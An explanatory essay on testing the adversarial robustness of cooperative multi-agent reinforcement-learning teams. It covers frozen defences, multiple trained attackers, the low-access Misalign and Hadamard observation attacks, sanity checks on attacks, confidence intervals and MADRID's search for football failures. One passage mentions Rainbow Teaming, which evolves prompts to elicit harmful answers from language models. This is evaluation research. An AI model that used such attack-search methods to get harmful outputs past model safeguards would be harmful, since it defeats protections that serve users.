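Small ambiguities in how a study describes its attacker can also make a large difference to the threat being tested. In the main text of the 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues, an attacker overrides a single agent's action with probability 0.2 at each step, but the appendix gives a probability of 1 for the learned attacker.

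The tester should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a long-standing principle in computer security. The team may keep a secret only if it can easily replace the secret and the attacker can't work it out by watching. For example, the team may hide the result of a coin flip that it repeats before each episode, but not which entrance it always guards, because the attacker learns that in one practice game.

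The next step is to freeze the team's networks and any settings the designers could still adjust. Its agents may still update their beliefs and memories during an episode. If the team keeps learning while an attacker trains, the final score doesn't measure any single version of the team. If the designers adjust the defence after seeing the results, the test attackers are no longer unseen.

Choosing which saved version of a team to keep is also an adjustment. Li, Mao and colleagues recommend early stopping, which in their study means keeping the version with the highest combined score for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience (how well the team recovers once a disturbance ends). They report that this raised robustness by 13.62% on average. Some improvement was almost certain, because the same scores were used to pick the version and to measure the gain. Testing the chosen version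 on disturbances that weren't used to choose it would give a fairer figure.

### Training several attackers

The tester now trains new attackers against the frozen team. One attacker is not enough, because its training may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, as happened to several attackers in Go. Repeating the training with different random seeds guards against an unlucky run, but every run of one algorithm may share a weakness, so the tester also needs several algorithms. Different starting points help an attacker avoid getting stuck on a mediocre strategy.

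At least one attacker should target the defence's own mechanism. Tramèr and colleagues began each re-test by reading the original paper for reasons the defence might fail, then built attacks from those ideas. For BATPAL, such an attacker might cooperate until its teammates trust it, and then attack.

Each attacker should get at least as much training compute as the defence did, unless it succeeds sooner. Most of the successful Go attacks used far less compute than the defence. If an attacker fails after using only 1% of the defence's compute, the result doesn't show whether the team is robust or the attacker needed more training.

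The tester should publish each attacker's learning curve, which plots the team's reward as the attacker trains. If the curve is still falling when training ends, the team's reported score is probably too high. Even if the curve is level, the attacker may still improve, since progress can come suddenly, as it did for the original attack on KataGo. After a long plateau, starting again from a different attacker may be a better use of compute than training the same one for longer.

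### Transferred attackers and attacks with little access

The tester should next run the team against attackers trained against other teams. These take little extra compute and can expose a weakness that the newly trained attackers missed. The tester should also include crude attackers, such as an agent that acts at random or does nothing.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) presents two attacks on observations that need very little access to the team. In the first, called Misalign, the attacker can read and slightly alter what agents observe but never sees their actions, rewards or networks. The attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations, then uses PGD to find small changes that make these predictions as wrong as possible. Agents with conflicting observations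 should find it harder to coordinate. In StarCraft, for example, units that normally all shoot the weakest enemy might each see a different enemy as the weakest.

In the second attack, called Hadamard, the attacker can't even read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's observation, with the patterns perpendicular to one another. With two agents that each observe two numbers, the patterns could be (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε). The products of matching entries add up to ε² − ε² = 0, so the two agents' observations shift in perpendicular directions.

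Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on undefended teams in 22 foraging, warehouse and StarCraft tasks. In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of them matched or beat an attack trained to imitate the team from its observations and actions. Recordings of 1,000 time steps were enough to train a strong Misalign attack. Hadamard did more damage than random noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but not clearly more in three of the six StarCraft battles.

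Misalign was also nearly as effective as an attack with full access to the team's networks in two of those battles. However, the full-access attack is a weak comparison because it only tried to make each agent's preferred action less likely, whatever the agent did instead. Attacks with that goal were far from the worst case in the experiments by Standen and colleagues.

The study also shows why the threat model should state the attacker's goal. In one foraging task, the strongest Misalign attack made episodes almost four times as long. A tester who checked only whether the team finished could miss the delay, which would matter for robots that run on batteries.

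### Larger budgets and other channels

The tester then repeats the attacks with budgets from zero to well past the training value. A result at one budget can't show whether the team weakens gradually or collapses suddenly at larger ones. ROMANCE's win rate, for example, halved when the attacker gained six extra forced actions. The tester has to retrain the attackers at each budget so that they learn to use all of it.

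A good score against an attack with a small budget may reflect a team's general skill more than its hardening. Li, Mao and colleagues found that under mild disturbances, the teams that performed best in ordinary conditions also tended to be the most robust. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage.

After changing the attack budget, the tester changes the channel, for example from actions to observations, and labels the results as belonging to a different threat model. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an attack outside the stated threat model is useful research but doesn't break the defence, because the designers never claimed to stop it. Anyone planning to deploy the team still needs these results.

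The study by Li, Mao and colleagues is the broadest evidence that each channel needs its own test. They tested frozen teams that had trained without attackers. The number of evaluations came from

5 random seeds × 27 test settings × 18 tasks × 34 training configurations = 82,620

Six of the 13 disturbances altered observations, six altered actions, and one changed the environment, for example by making obstacles larger. The researchers measured each team's performance during a disturbance and again in a new episode that began where the disturbance had left the team. Including an undisturbed baseline, there were 27 settings. The study took about 230,000 hours on consumer graphics cards.

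Robustness scores agreed much more closely between attacks on the same channel than between attacks on different channels, so a tester with limited compute can more safely drop one of several similar observation attacks than a whole channel. This advice is tentative for hardened teams, because hardening against one observation attack might make a team's scores under the other observation attacks less alike.

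A team's performance during a disturbance can also differ from its recovery afterward. In one quadrotor task, a team couldn't hold its position during an attack but reached its goals after the attack ended. If the threat model includes brief attacks, the tester should measure both performance and recovery.

Training settings also had a large effect. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting affected performance more than changing the learning algorithm. When Li, Mao and colleagues picked the best settings for each task, robustness rose by an average of 34.78%. When they applied the settings to ERNIE, its robustness rose by 65.83%. Every defence in a comparison should therefore get the same tuning effort. If designers tune their own defence but leave its rivals at default settings, they may mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of the defence.

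### Three checks on the attacks

Before trusting a high score, the tester should check that the attacks work. A larger attack budget should never help the team, because the attacker can leave the extra budget unused. Suppose the team wins 60% of its games when the attacker has six forced actions and 70% when it has eight. The tester should first play more games, in case the rise is noise. If the rise persists, the attacker with eight actions is using them poorly, and the tester can continue training it from the policy of the attacker with six. Until this produces a stronger attack, the tester can conclude only that the team's worst-case win rate with eight forced actions is at most 60%.

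In one of the foraging tasks, Misalign shortened episodes by about 6% with ε = 0.1 and by 10% with ε = 0.15, but lengthened them by 2% with ε = 0.2. A tester who cared about delay couldn't conclude from the first two results that the team resists small changes, because each result comes from only 50 episodes and may be noise, and because Misalign isn't designed to cause delay.

An attacker trained against the frozen team should also do at least as much damage as a transferred attacker with the same powers, since it could have learned the same policy. If ACT was trained against BATPAL, it fails this check in BATPAL's cross-play table, where the attacker trained with EIR-MAPPO did far more damage. An attacker that fails can be trained further, starting from the transferred attacker's policy. Until it passes, the transferred attacker's result should be reported instead.

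The last check gives the attacker unlimited power, which should guarantee success. For a team, this means control of every agent at every step. In SMAC, the attacker could then march the whole team into enemy fire, so the team should win no battles. If the team still wins some, the test itself probably has a mistake, such as forced actions that never reach the game or a reward with the wrong sign. This check takes little compute, so it is worth doing before the long training runs.

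A failed check means the attack is faulty, and the team's high score can't count as evidence of robustness until the tester fixes the attack. Passing is only weak reassurance, because an attack can pass all three checks and still miss the team's worst weakness.

### Episodes and training runs

BATPAL's win rate of 0.72 under ACT came from 250 battles. For a win rate p over n independent episodes, the standard error is

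√(p · (1 − p) / n) = √(0.72 · 0.28 / 250) ≈ 0.028

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.06, or 0.66 to 0.78. The interval covers only chance variation in battles between one trained team and one attacker. Retraining the same defence with another random seed would produce a different team, perhaps with a very different win rate.

Suppose five training runs produce teams that win 0.60, 0.66, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.84 of their games against the same attacker, with 250 games each. The average is again 0.72. Treating all 1,250 games as independent gives an interval of ±0.025. But the five teams' win rates have a standard deviation of 0.095, so the standard error of their average is 0.095 / √5, or 0.042. With only five runs, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval is ±0.12. Even a million games per team would narrow it only to about ±0.11, so the tester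 needs more training runs.

Researchers often neglect this source of uncertainty. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative teams and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Most papers used few training runs. Reported results for QMIX on the same SMAC map also varied widely, even between papers that used the same game version and training length.

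The choice of maps can change a conclusion too. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which QMIX had beaten VDN, a simpler algorithm, across 14 SMAC maps. Using only six of those maps, a typical number for a paper, they found no difference in final performance. Testers should therefore choose the maps before seeing any results.

Gorsane and colleagues recommend reporting average performance with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This measure is a poor choice for robustness. If six of eight teams win 80% of their games under attack and two win none, the ordinary mean is 60%, but the interquartile mean is 80% because it excludes the two teams that failed.

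### The worst result beside the mean

The mean alone can hide a serious weakness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker might cause it every time.

Averaging a team's win rate over its members can hide the same kind of problem. Suppose a team of five units wins 90% of games when an attacker controls any one of the first three, 50% when it controls the fourth, and 40% when it controls the fifth. The average is 72%, but an attacker that can choose its unit will reduce the team's win rate to 40%.

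If several training runs each produce a team, the tester should find the worst attacker for each team before averaging across teams. Suppose one team scores 30% against attacker A and 90% against attacker B, and another team does the reverse. The average score against each attacker is 60%, which makes the defence look fairly robust, but each team scores only 30% against its worst attacker.

Taking the lowest of several noisy results introduces error. If the team's true win rate is exactly 72% against every attacker, the lowest result will usually be below 72% by chance. The table shows roughly what the lowest result would be on average.

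| Attackers tested | 50 episodes each | 250 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% | 71% |
| 10 | 62% | 68% | 70% |
| 20 | 60% | 67% | 69% |

A defence tested against more attackers, or over fewer episodes per attacker, will look worse even if it is equally robust. The lowest result may fall below the true robust value, so it is not a reliable upper bound on that value.

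To correct this, the tester uses the first set of episodes only to pick the most damaging attacker, then plays a new set against that attacker and reports the second result. In the example, the second result averages 72% regardless of the number of attackers. If the attackers differ in strength, the tester may pick one that is not quite the most damaging, but the team's true win rate against it is still an upper bound on the robust value. A larger second set also narrows the interval, to about ±0.03 with 1,000 episodes.

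Published studies report several such minimums. For each budget, Andam and colleagues report the most damaging of five kinds of random noise. This makes the random baseline look slightly stronger than it is, so the comparison slightly understates the advantage of their own attacks. Li, Mao and colleagues define robustness as an average, but for changes to the environment they report the worst of 50 sampled episodes. That figure reflects both hard conditions and bad luck, and it isn't comparable with their other scores.

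### Searching for varied failures

Attackers trained only to lower the reward may all find the same weakness. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for many different situations in which a finished team plays badly. The paper applies its method, MADRID, to TiZero, a team trained for 45 days to play eleven-a-side football in a simulator.

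MADRID changes only where the players and the ball start. For each starting position, it compares TiZero with a reference team that plays against TiZero from the same place:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

Here V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal within 128 time steps. The 51 reference teams are three scripted teams and 48 versions of TiZero saved at different stages of training. A positive regret means that another team did better from the same position, so TiZero's failure was avoidable.

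To keep the failures varied, MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the location of the ball and stores one starting position per cell for each reference team. It repeatedly takes a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and estimates the regret. If the new position has higher regret than the one stored in its cell, MADRID replaces the stored one.

In the positions that MADRID found, the reference teams scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, although most of those teams were weaker overall. The positions also exposed habits that an average score would not have revealed. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

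The regret estimates are probably too high, because each one averages only four repetitions and MADRID keeps the highest. Suppose TiZero and a reference team are evenly matched, and each scores in 20% of short games. The true regret would be zero, but the highest of 100 such estimates would average about 1.1. But Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a version that kept the highest estimates and chose every position at random. That version had a similar bias but found less regret, so MADRID's search evidently found more than lucky results. Replaying the stored positions in new games would show how much of the regret is real.

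Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes Rainbow Teaming, a related search method that evolves a varied collection of prompts that elicit harmful or mistaken answers from language models. A tester could sort attacks on a hardened team into cells by which agent the attacker strikes and when the attack begins, then see whether the team fails in one situation or in many.

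MADRID can place players anywhere, but an attacker has to reach a position through play. A failure from an artificial starting position therefore doesn't lower the team's robust value unless an attacker can reach that position within its budget. The tester can check this by training an attacker to steer the game there.
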